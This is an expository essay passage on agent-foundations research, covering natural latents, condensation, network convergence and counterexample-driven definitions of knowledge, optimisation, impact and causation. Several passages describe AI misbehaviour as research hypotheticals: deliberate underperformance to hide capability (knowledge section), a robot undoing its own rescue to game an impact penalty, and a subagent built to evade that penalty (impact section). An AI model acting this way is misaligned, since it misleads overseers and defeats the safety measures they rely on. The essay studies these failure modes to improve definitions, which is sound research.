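The system therefore needs a pointer from the variable in her model to the right variable in its own. The right variable may not exist, for example if someone wants to please the spirits of their ancestors or has wishes based on a mistaken picture of free will. The person may also never have estimated the variable's value, because people work out most things only when they need to. Even complete observations may not settle that value. If the system has a variable that tracks the son's safety, somebody still has to find it among the others.

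### Labels that fit too many concepts

One seemingly easy way to create a pointer is to train a machine on labelled examples. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their values. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard had already replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled.

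The machine can also count a molecular smiley face as a smile without being fooled. If none of the training pictures showed such a face, the labels fit a concept that includes molecular smiley faces just as well as one that excludes them. If a black-and-white picture has only two pixels, there are 4 possible pictures and 16 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Labelling three of the pictures leaves two ways, which differ only on the fourth. With 256 pixels on each side, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, so any realistic number of labels leaves an astronomical number of ways to sort the rest. What the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some generalisations rather than others that fit the examples equally well.

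Yudkowsky also argued that the boundaries of many concepts depend on what people want them for. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone counting happy people would leave her out. New technology also creates cases that old examples don't cover. Labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece don't show whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody labelling them needed to consider that question. Even a perfect concept of a human smile would be a bad goal for a powerful system, which could satisfy it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

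The counting argument is weaker when applied to real learners. Children learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have strong biases about which concepts a word might mean, and those biases must be similar to other people's. If AI systems share these biases, a few labels may be enough to identify the concept "tree". Shared biases would help much less with "wellbeing" if what counts as wellbeing depends on moral judgements that nobody has made yet.

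### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect shared biases. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) divides it into two claims. The first is that many different learning systems come to use similar abstractions, meaning summaries that leave out most of the detail. The second is that these summaries can be described mathematically as information that appears in many parts of a system, or that the system conserves.

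A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction, which have lasting effects, and so would a bird or a robot nearby. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because any effect the hairs have on it is quickly lost in noise. A tree's DNA sequence is useful for similar reasons. An observer can learn a lot about the many similar trees from the sequence of one, whereas if only one tree were left in the universe, much of its sequence would be no help in predicting anything elsewhere.

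### Natural latents

The main attempt to make this precise is a definition of a natural latent. Suppose a system has two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and Alice models them with a latent variable *A*. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, require two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows *A*, the parts are independent, so seeing one tells her nothing more about the other. In symbols, *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *A*) = 0.
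- Redundancy: Alice can work out *A* from either part alone, so *H*(*A* | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(*A* | *X*₂) = 0.

*H*(*A* | *X*₁) is the average uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains after she sees *X*₁.

Suppose someone cuts two pieces from a sheet of coloured paper and crumples each separately. The colour is a natural latent because it is the only thing the pieces share and Alice can read it from either one. The colour together with the first piece's creases also satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because she can't see those creases on the second piece. The fact that both pieces are paper satisfies redundancy, but it doesn't explain why they are the same colour. Mediation therefore prevents a latent from leaving out shared information, and redundancy prevents it from including anything else.

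Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas in equilibrium. One small region of the gas is enough to estimate its temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in two well-separated regions are approximately independent.

Now suppose Bob models the same parts with his own latent, *B*. He makes the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ as Alice, and *B* also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can work out her latent from every such *B* if and only if hers is natural.

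The proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice can compute *A* either as *f*₁(*X*₁) or as *f*₂(*X*₂), for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Given Bob's latent *B*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. Since they are also always equal, they cannot vary, and *A* has only one possible value given *B*. For the other direction, Bob could use all of *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *X*₁ is known. Alice must then be able to compute *A* from *X*₁ alone. Bob could also use *X*₂, so she must be able to compute *A* from *X*₂ alone. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

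If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information. This is much stronger agreement than making the same predictions.

Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. If Bob's latent leaves at most δ bits of mutual information between the parts, and either part leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about *A*, then

*H*(*A* | *B*) ≤ δ + 2ε.

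To see why, suppose someone knows *B* and then sees *X*₁. At most ε bits of uncertainty about *A* remain, so their uncertainty before seeing *X*₁ was at most ε bits plus the information *X*₁ gave them about *A*. That information is at most δ bits about *X*₂, plus at most ε bits about whatever *X*₂ leaves uncertain in *A*. Knowing *B* alone therefore leaves at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about *A*, so small violations of the conditions cause only small losses in translation.

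### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and its probability of heads is unknown but near 0.5. Let *X*₁ be the first 500 flips and *X*₂ the last 500. If Alice knows the coin's bias, she learns nothing about one batch from the other, so mediation holds exactly. If she doesn't know the bias, she can estimate it from either batch with a typical error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 0.022, and the two estimates typically differ by about 0.03. Each batch could be any of 2^500 sequences, and the two have little in common except the bias.

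One flip gives almost no information about the bias, so if Alice treats every flip as a separate part, each part is a very poor guide to the latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping observations.

No finite batch, however large, reveals every digit of the bias, so Alice has to round it to keep the remaining uncertainty small in bits. Suppose every bias in a wide range around 0.5 is equally likely, and she rounds to the nearest 0.1. One batch then leaves about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value on average, mostly from biases near a boundary such as 0.45. The batches also share almost 0.4 bits that the rounded value doesn't explain, because both contain information about the digits she dropped. Coarser rounding reduces the uncertainty but increases the unexplained shared information.

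Wentworth and Lorell do their own calculation for a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. A second batch of 1,000 leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5. By their bound, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits. Treating the errors for the two batches separately halves this limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch gives the answer exactly. A latent that makes the batches independent therefore contains nearly all the information about which side came up more often, even if the person using it has never thought about coins in those terms.

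### Which latents exist, and who agrees on them

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from any of the parts with the same result, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90% of days. Any quantity that Alice could compute from either report would have to be the same even when the stations disagree, so it would be the same every day and could not explain why they usually agree. Without a latent, she leaves the 0.53 bits of information that the reports share unexplained. Using the first station's report as the latent accounts for that information, but the second station's report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first.

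The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example where their predictions differ slightly. Suppose two hard drives hold a million bits each. Alice thinks the drives contain independent random data. Bob agrees, except that he sees one chance in 10,000 that one drive is a copy of the other. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.0001, but Alice needs no latent, while Bob needs one that holds the copied data if there is a copy. Bob's latent contains about 100 bits of information on average.

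A reader of the post doubted that its result applies to realistic cases, such as two systems trained on somewhat different data. The doubt seems fair, but it means that someone has to show what realistic differences look like. A later theorem, in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, partly addresses the problem. If a latent is natural for a mixture of several models and stays natural when the mixture's weights change, then it is approximately natural for each model separately. The theorem was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property.

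Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that it is possible to recover hidden concepts from data if the classes in the data are diverse enough. The proof makes no assumptions about the type of concept and doesn't require a specific formula for how the concepts produce the data. When the classes are not diverse enough across the whole dataset, local comparisons between them can still identify some of the concepts.

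None of these theorems can establish that wellbeing is among the natural latents of the human world, or that human values are regular enough to have a definition. They also don't connect latents to words. A forest contains natural latents at many scales, from the genes of one species of fungus to the climate of the region, and most of them are unrelated to what people care about. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and AI systems would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world.

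### The 2023 objections

Jenner and colleagues thought abstractions were important for alignment, but considered Wentworth's theory much less complete than he had suggested. The 2025 theorem addresses some of their objections. Earlier results mostly concerned infinite limits, such as the information that remains over an unlimited distance. Such limits leave out information like a gear's speed of rotation, which matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Natural latents apply to finite systems, with explicit error bounds, and Wentworth and Lorell supply full proofs, which the earlier claims about redundant information lacked.

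Another objection was that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of zero or both to the right. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on. A physicist could also describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then only the centre of mass reveals the side. The redundancy disappears, though the physical situation is the same. Wentworth replied that influences in our universe are local, which gives everyone a strong reason to divide it into neighbouring regions. The reviewers were not convinced, because the centre of mass is also a reasonable variable. The 2025 theorem explicitly assumes, without justification, that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the system into parts.

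The most serious practical objection to these definitions is that information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. If Bob's latent is a copy of Alice's encrypted with a public key, his latent determines hers exactly, but she may never be able to extract it without the private key. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorem still measures agreement only in bits, so an AI system could have a latent equivalent to "tree" in a form that no person could find.

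The reviewers also wanted a proof that learning systems will end up with natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the most that a system can learn reliably from any one part, which is useful if some inputs may be missing. These reasons are sensible, but a proof would have to account for the training process. The reviewers also worried that nobody had run major experiments, though Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. He said he had run fairly simple checks on small image networks.

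### Condensation

A natural latent summarises everything a set of parts has in common, but people usually describe the world with many smaller concepts. In his theory of condensation, Sam Eisenstat (2025) looks for a whole system of latents at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with the example of an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions from a library of notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. A good library minimises the total amount of text that clerks fetch.

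Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another about population dynamics. Each needs 40 pages of its own, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations.

| Library | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 100 | 100 |
| One notebook per question | 60 | 120 |
| A third notebook for the shared material | 60 | 100 |

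The third library is at least as good as the others in both cases, and it contains differential equations as a separate concept. Judged by ordinary compression, it is equal to the first library, because both hold 100 pages. In the theory, the notebooks represent latent variables, their length represents entropy, and the questions represent variables that someone already wants to know about. The condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain.

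Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations agree in this sense: if each person collects all their latents that help to answer every question in a given set, either person can work out the other's collection from their own. An approximate version of the theorem applies when the condensations are not quite perfect.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that natural latents are a simple special case of condensation. Any approximate natural latent can be turned into an approximate condensation with at most double the error, and the theorem that two natural latents determine each other follows from Eisenstat's. Their example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does perfectly on all 36 points together, but very badly on most smaller sets. Separate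 latents for the centre of each cluster and group do much better on these smaller sets.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible. In the earlier example of a leaking device, any two of the radio, electricity and key bits are independent, so no pair has any information in common to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks of one bit each hold three bits in total, but all the answers together contain only two, because any two bits determine the third. Demski adds that the theory, like natural latents, leaves out the amount of computation required, and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. He accepts the rule mainly because it leads to good theorems.

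*Research directions in condensation* (2026) asks for more realistic examples. Its simplest example uses dice with unknown biases, where each observation might be the sum of two rolls. In a visual scene, which is harder, one latent variable might describe a tree's position and rough shape, and another might describe a branch. People can infer the tree's shape without looking at the branch if it is small, but not if it is large, and then the two concepts are no longer cleanly separate. For a random walk, two sensible sets of latents may not match one to one, and the best available result may be that a few latents in one set approximately determine each latent in the other. This weaker agreement would make it harder to say which latent a word refers to.

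### Whether separately trained networks agree

Experiments can test whether different networks form similar concepts without first settling how to describe concepts mathematically. The evidence that Jenner and colleagues reviewed in 2023 was mixed. Image networks often developed similar internal features, but some features appeared in only one network. In one set of experiments on mathematical groups, networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data still learned different representations.

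In 2025, Rishi Jha and three colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Each model uses its own coordinates, so another model can't use its lists directly. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between pairs of models without showing it the same text in both forms, so it had to rely on the overall arrangement of the texts in each model. For the best pairs, the translated lists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the lists the second model would have produced, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. The translator could also match more than 8,000 shuffled texts without error. This is good evidence of shared structure that a computer can find, which the theorems don't guarantee. However, all the models had learned from large amounts of human writing, so the result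 is weak evidence about a system with very different experience.

Measures of similarity can also exaggerate how alike networks are. Fabian Gröger and two colleagues reported in 2026 that some common measures rise with a network's size even when the networks aren't really converging. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the data. Most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared, but significant similarity remained in which items were close neighbours.

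Even models that really agree on ordinary inputs may disagree in new conditions. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in random details of this final training, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Jenner and colleagues cite this work as evidence against strong universality.

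Strong optimisation is a harder test than new sentences, because an average over ordinary texts, such as a cosine similarity of 0.92, doesn't limit how large a disagreement a search could find. Checking one network against another would miss the many mistakes they share, such as both classifying an image as a smile when it doesn't show one. Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny change to an image that makes one network misclassify it often does the same to separately trained networks.

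## Searching for counterexamples: knowledge, optimisation and impact

A computer can find the tiny changes that fool an image network because it can try millions of images whose correct labels people already know. It can't search for mistakes in a definition of knowledge or impact this way, because someone has to judge whether each new case is knowledge or impact. Researchers therefore build the cases by hand, and they have done this long enough that some concepts now have a record of proposed definitions and the counterexamples that refuted them.

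### A procedure for testing a candidate

Suppose someone defines a useful nail as a pointed piece of steel between 2 and 15 centimetres long. A nail of very soft steel that bends at the first blow fits the definition but is useless, so the definition is too broad. A copper roofing nail is useful but doesn't fit, so the definition is also too narrow. A tester should look for both kinds of mistake, because fixing one often causes the other. Requiring hard steel, for example, would exclude the soft nails but also some good ones.

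The tester then decides whether a counterexample matters. The copper nail, for example, doesn't matter to a factory that has only steel. If a counterexample does matter, the tester can change a clause of the definition or give up the idea behind it. A definition that survives still has to pass the acid test of proof and experiment in *Why Agent Foundations?*. It needs both because a proof covers only the properties someone thought to prove, while an experiment can reveal a property nobody thought of, but only in the systems people try.

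In a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu divided this work between two imaginary characters. Builder proposes a solution, and Breaker tries to describe a situation in which it fails. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) treats this as cooperation, with each character guarding against a different kind of error. Builder gives an argument for safety that rests on a few plausible, clearly stated assumptions. Breaker can show that an assumption is implausible, or find a case that meets all the assumptions and still ends badly. Builder then repairs the argument by adding detail or another explicit assumption.

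In the 2021 report, any counterexample counts, however improbable. Demski thinks the method also works with probabilities, as long as Builder explains why a counterexample is improbable. One improbable case may suggest many similar ones that together are too probable to ignore. The best counterexamples rule out as many related proposals as possible. A fussy technical objection is a good sign for the proposal, because Breaker would have raised a more basic objection if there were one.

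A reader objected that the method pushes people to treat a speculative danger as established, and so to abandon simple proposals for contorted ones. For example, whether a system rewarded for approaching diamonds comes to value diamonds or the reward process may depend on details of training that researchers can study. Demski replied that Builder can make that argument, and that researchers can return to a proposal after a counterexample has made it look unpromising. He also said that true names sound "like magic", and he found the idea restrictive because some good designs work only up to a stated amount of optimisation. He would settle for descriptions robust enough for a particular plan.

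### Knowledge

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asked what it means, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system. He gave a practical reason for asking in the discussion of *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). If a robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology, he would want to know, and might switch it off. He couldn't rely on its answers, or even its bets, because a deceptive system might lose money on purpose to seem less capable, so he needed a definition that he could apply to its insides.

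His first candidate definition was that knowledge accumulates in a region if the region comes to look more like the thing it represents. This is too narrow. A paper map looks somewhat like a coastline, but a computer can store the same map as zeros and ones that look nothing like a coast.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how something represents the facts, but it is far too broad. When light bounces off people and lands on a rock, it slightly changes the rock's electrons, so the rock gains a lot of information about human affairs.

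Flint next restricted the definition to systems with a digital abstraction layer, which groups a system's detailed physical states into larger ones, such as 0 and 1, so that people can predict how the larger states will change without knowing the details. A rock has no such layer, so it no longer counts. A video camera has one, and if it records constantly, it stores much more information than a person remembers. By this definition, the camera would have more knowledge than the person, even though the person can build models from what they see and act on them.

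The remaining candidate defines knowledge by its effect on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) starts from the point that knowledge makes a system more dependent on the state of the world. For example, a computer that has worked out a satellite's position and is about to send it a single message will do badly if the satellite is anywhere else.

This suggests an experiment with go-karts. Someone freezes the world just as a kart enters a right turn, replaces the turn with a left one, and compares how the kart does with how it would have done if the turn had been a left one all along. Suppose a kart that plans ahead takes 10 seconds for an ordinary left turn but 14 after the swap, because it had already committed to going right. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself, which takes 20 seconds either way. The swap slows only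 the planning kart, so only that kart had knowledge of the turn. Adding a data recorder to the simple kart doesn't change its result, because the kart doesn't use the recordings, so the test gives the right answer in the case where the previous candidate failed.

Flint rejected this definition because of a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Nobody's actions ever depended on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated, though anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen the knowledge on paper. The test also seems too broad, because it would count rust as knowledge of rain. A kart that has rusted on a wet track will do worse on a dry track than if it had been on the dry one from the start.

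One reader defended mutual information and accepted that a rock has knowledge of human affairs, at least when we consider it as a quantum object. Flint answered that he was interested in information that is ready for use, even if this stretches the ordinary meaning of "knowledge". Another reader suggested measuring how much access to the object shortens the shortest program that produces a fact, but soon withdrew the idea. A fact can have a short program that takes impossibly long to run, so program length doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract.

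Wentworth's comment seems more promising. He described information as a constraint on what someone can do. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way, and a note that identifies the iron lets him treat them differently. On this view, the ship's map counts as knowledge even if nobody reads it, because it would let a reader act differently. But a reader with unlimited skill could also learn about human affairs from the rock, so anyone who used this definition would have to state what the reader can do, as cryptographers state what an attacker can compute. Flint's sequence ended without a definition, and he thought that if no definition could cover unused knowledge, people should at least understand why.

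### Optimisation as an unlikely result

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a way of counting them. We find the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, and express it in bits:

bits = log₂(1 / fraction at least as good).

An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit, and one in the top 1/1,024 scores 10.

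The number of bits depends on how we count the possible outcomes, even when the hole and the preference stay the same. Suppose a machine has to dig a square hole with sides of up to 32 metres, the smaller the better, and it digs one with sides of 1 metre. If we count equal ranges of side length equally, this hole is in the top 1/32, which is 5 bits. If we count equal ranges of area equally, it is in the top 1/1,024, which is 10 bits.

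The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score measures how unlikely an outcome at least this good would be by default. But a reader pointed out that getting a taco is likely in Berkeley and unlikely in a desert, and that working out such probabilities is most of the problem. The same reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They take the same effort to press but get vastly different scores.

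Yudkowsky also wanted a high score to be evidence that an optimiser exists, but a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* showed that it may not be. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of exactly 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result at least that good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by default.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan gave examples of things that might count as optimisers but clearly aren't. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle. If each of 100 molecules would otherwise be inside or outside with equal probability, keeping them all inside amounts to 100 bits of optimisation for anyone who wants the water there. A person's liver helps them earn money, in the sense that they would earn much less without it, but it seems absurd to call the liver an optimiser for money.

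### Optimisation as recovery from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint replaced improbability with robustness. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target configurations, and still does so after a disturbance. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. It still reaches the same answer if someone changes the estimate while it is running. Builders with a blueprint also qualify, because they would rebuild a wall that someone removed overnight. Billiard balls rolling around a table do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

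The bottle cap no longer counts as an optimising system, because its starting and target configurations are the same and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint rejected the question of whether the liver is an optimiser. A person and the economy around them may together form an optimising system, but no single part has to do the optimising, just as no single part of a planet-and-star system does the orbiting.

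Robustness also comes in degrees. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley unless a barrier blocks it, and a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The robot makes the system more robust in most ways but introduces a weakness, since a small change to its code could make it carry the ball to the top instead.

The definition has its own problem with counting configurations. A reader considered a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. With a 10-bit variable, the program takes 1,024 starting values to one target. With 1,000 bits, the basin is vastly larger relative to the target, but the program is hardly a better optimiser. Adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero has the same effect on any system. Flint requires the target set to be small but gives no threshold, and another reader asked whether one configuration fewer than the basin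 would be small enough.

The essay is also inconsistent about satellites. It says a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because a push puts it into a different orbit and it doesn't return to the original one. Later it gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that cycles stably through its target configurations. The earlier statement is correct under Flint's definition.

A broader objection is that the ball in the valley shouldn't count as optimisation. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", and notes that most people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. Flint deliberately chose a definition that includes them. Whether this is a mistake depends on the definition's purpose. A researcher who wants to find systems that will resist interference has a reason to include the ball, but one looking for dangerous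 plans inside an AI system doesn't.

### Six requirements for a measure of optimisation

*Optimisation Measures* (2023) took Shannon's route and started from requirements. The measure compares the default distribution with the one that results from an agent's action, given a utility function. It should satisfy six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce small changes in the score.
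- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- The score of a random mixture of two results is the weighted average of their scores.

There was also an informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird.

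Yudkowsky's measure fails several of these. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. The measure gives them scores of 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the worst or the best outcome has an expected utility of only 2, but its average score is 0.79 bits.

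One attempted repair in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts utility above the worst outcome instead of probability. An outcome's score depends on the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good, and a smaller share gives a higher score. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits. The post reports that adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can make the score as low as one likes. This seems to be a mistake. If we add an outcome worth −1,000, the best outcome's share becomes 1,004/3,007 and its score rises to 1.58 bits, about what it gets on Yudkowsky's measure. The repair still fails, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score in either direction.

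*Optimisation Measures* then proves that any measure meeting all six conditions is the gain in expected utility over the default, expressed in some chosen unit. In the example, the default expected utility is 2.33. If the unit is the difference between the best and worst outcomes, the guaranteed middle outcome scores (3 − 2.33)/4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. Such a measure is sensible but adds nothing to the original utility function, so the post counts it as uninteresting. The theorem doesn't rule out a cleverer choice of unit, but the post treats it as moderately strong evidence against finding a measure that is also interesting.

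Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about mixtures. His measure is the smallest change to the default distribution needed to reach an expected utility at least this high, so an agent gets no credit for disturbing the world more than necessary. The post measures the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and proves that the resulting measure meets the other five conditions.

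A simple case suggests that the five conditions aren't enough. Yudkowsky's 2008 post describes a switch that determines whether the world survives. Suppose the switch is equally likely to be in either position by default, and an agent sets it to the safe one. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit. The post calculates Garrabrant's measure as the average, under the default distribution, of the logarithm of the default probability divided by the new one. The unsafe position has a default probability of 0.5 and a new probability of 0, so the score is infinite. If the agent made the safe position only 90% likely, the score would be 0.74 bits. Taking the divergence in the other direction gives 1 bit for certainty, so the problem may be easy to fix, but the proof alone didn't reveal it.

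A reader also questioned the conditions. A menial job may earn more than a successful armed robbery, but the robbery seems harder to pull off, so it isn't obvious that the robbery should score lower on optimisation. One reply was that people may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. If so, there are at least two intended concepts, the difficulty of a result and its desirability, and we shouldn't expect one number to capture both. The post suggests that utility functions may already be the true name of optimisation, that preference orderings may be a better basis, or that the search needs a clear use to guide it.

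### Impact on the world

Some researchers hoped to make powerful AI systems safer by penalising their impact on the world, so that a badly chosen goal would do limited damage. For example, a robot fetching coffee should not break a vase on the way, even if its goal doesn't mention vases. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* opens with the strict requirement that no clever strategy should let an advanced agent evade such a penalty.

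Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. In a simple version, each state counts as reachable or not, and the penalty is the fraction of states that the agent has put out of reach. Suppose a room contains a vase that is whole or broken and a box that is on the left or the right, which gives four possible states. A robot that moves the box can move it back, so all four states remain reachable and the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

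Each choice of baseline creates a different problem. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating their lunch. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, this problem goes away, but the robot can be rewarded for undoing its own good work. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise break at the end of a conveyor belt. In the full version of the measure, a state counts for less if it takes longer to reach. After the rescue, the states where the vase is broken are several steps away, so the robot receives a penalty. It can remove the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward for the rescue.

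A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But suppose the robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will later blow a vase over if the door stays open. After the robot has opened the door, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close it, though in this case people would want the robot to undo its action.

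Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, looks at how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which need not be goals that anyone holds. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is proportional to

Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|,

where *Qᵢ* is the score the agent could go on to achieve on goal *i*. Suppose it could score 10 on one of these goals after waiting. An action that reduced this to 4 would have a penalty of 6, and one that gave it enough resources to score 25 would have a penalty of 15. The measure therefore discourages gaining power as well as destroying things. It also had some experimental success. In 2020, Turner and two colleagues found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal prevented many side effects in SafeLife, a fairly complex simulated environment.

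In Stuart Armstrong's counterexample, the agent builds a helper, or subagent, that pursues the main task without any penalty. If the agent could command the helper freely, it could score 25 on the other goal, so it also programs the helper to get in the agent's way just enough to keep that score at 10. The penalty is then |10 − 10| = 0, however much the helper changes the world. A similar helper can weaken relative reachability by keeping the agent itself able to reach the states it could have reached before.

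The experiments did not reveal this loophole because their agents could not build anything as sophisticated as a subagent. Closing it by forbidding agents from building subagents would require a definition of a subagent, and ordinary tools and programs differ from subagents only in degree. Turner's starting requirement rules out a measure with this loophole. He had also published a list of requirements for grading impact measures, but by July 2020 he no longer endorsed grading them that way.

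### Actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists have searched for counterexamples in the same way when trying to define actual causation, the relation between a particular event and what caused it. The simplest definition is that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The definition wrongly implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, because it would have broken without her throw.

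Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more complex definition in 2001, using equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it once we hold some other variables at suitable values. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. The definition adds conditions so that the chosen values don't create a dependence unrelated to what happened.

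In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which those conditions were too weak. In the example, a prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl shoots. Ann loads the gun, but Bob doesn't shoot and Carl does. If Bob had shot and Carl hadn't, the prisoner's death would have depended on whether Ann loaded the gun. Under the 2001 definition, Ann's loading the gun is therefore a cause of the death, even though only Carl shot.

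Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version requires the result to still occur when we change only some of the other variables. If Carl doesn't shoot and Bob still doesn't either, the prisoner lives even though Ann loaded the gun, so she is no longer a cause. Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 by letting us hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Carl then still shoots unless we change his shot as part of the proposed cause, and Ann is again not a cause of the death. Suzy's throw is a cause under all three versions.

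Halpern also showed that the 2001 definition gives the right answer about Ann if the model has an extra variable for whether Bob fires a loaded gun. A counterexample can therefore be a reason to change the model instead of the definition, which makes it harder to tell when a definition has failed.

No such repair can handle certain other cases. Suppose lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Most people would call each of them a cause, or at least part of one. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The person survives, and either the antidote or the assassin's decision would have been enough. Few people would say that the antidote caused the survival. But the equations are the same in both cases, since the outcome happens if either of two things happens, and both do. A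 definition that uses only the equations has to treat the antidote exactly like the lightning. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock responded by adding information about which events are normal, such as the fact that people don't usually poison coffee.

### When repairs converge

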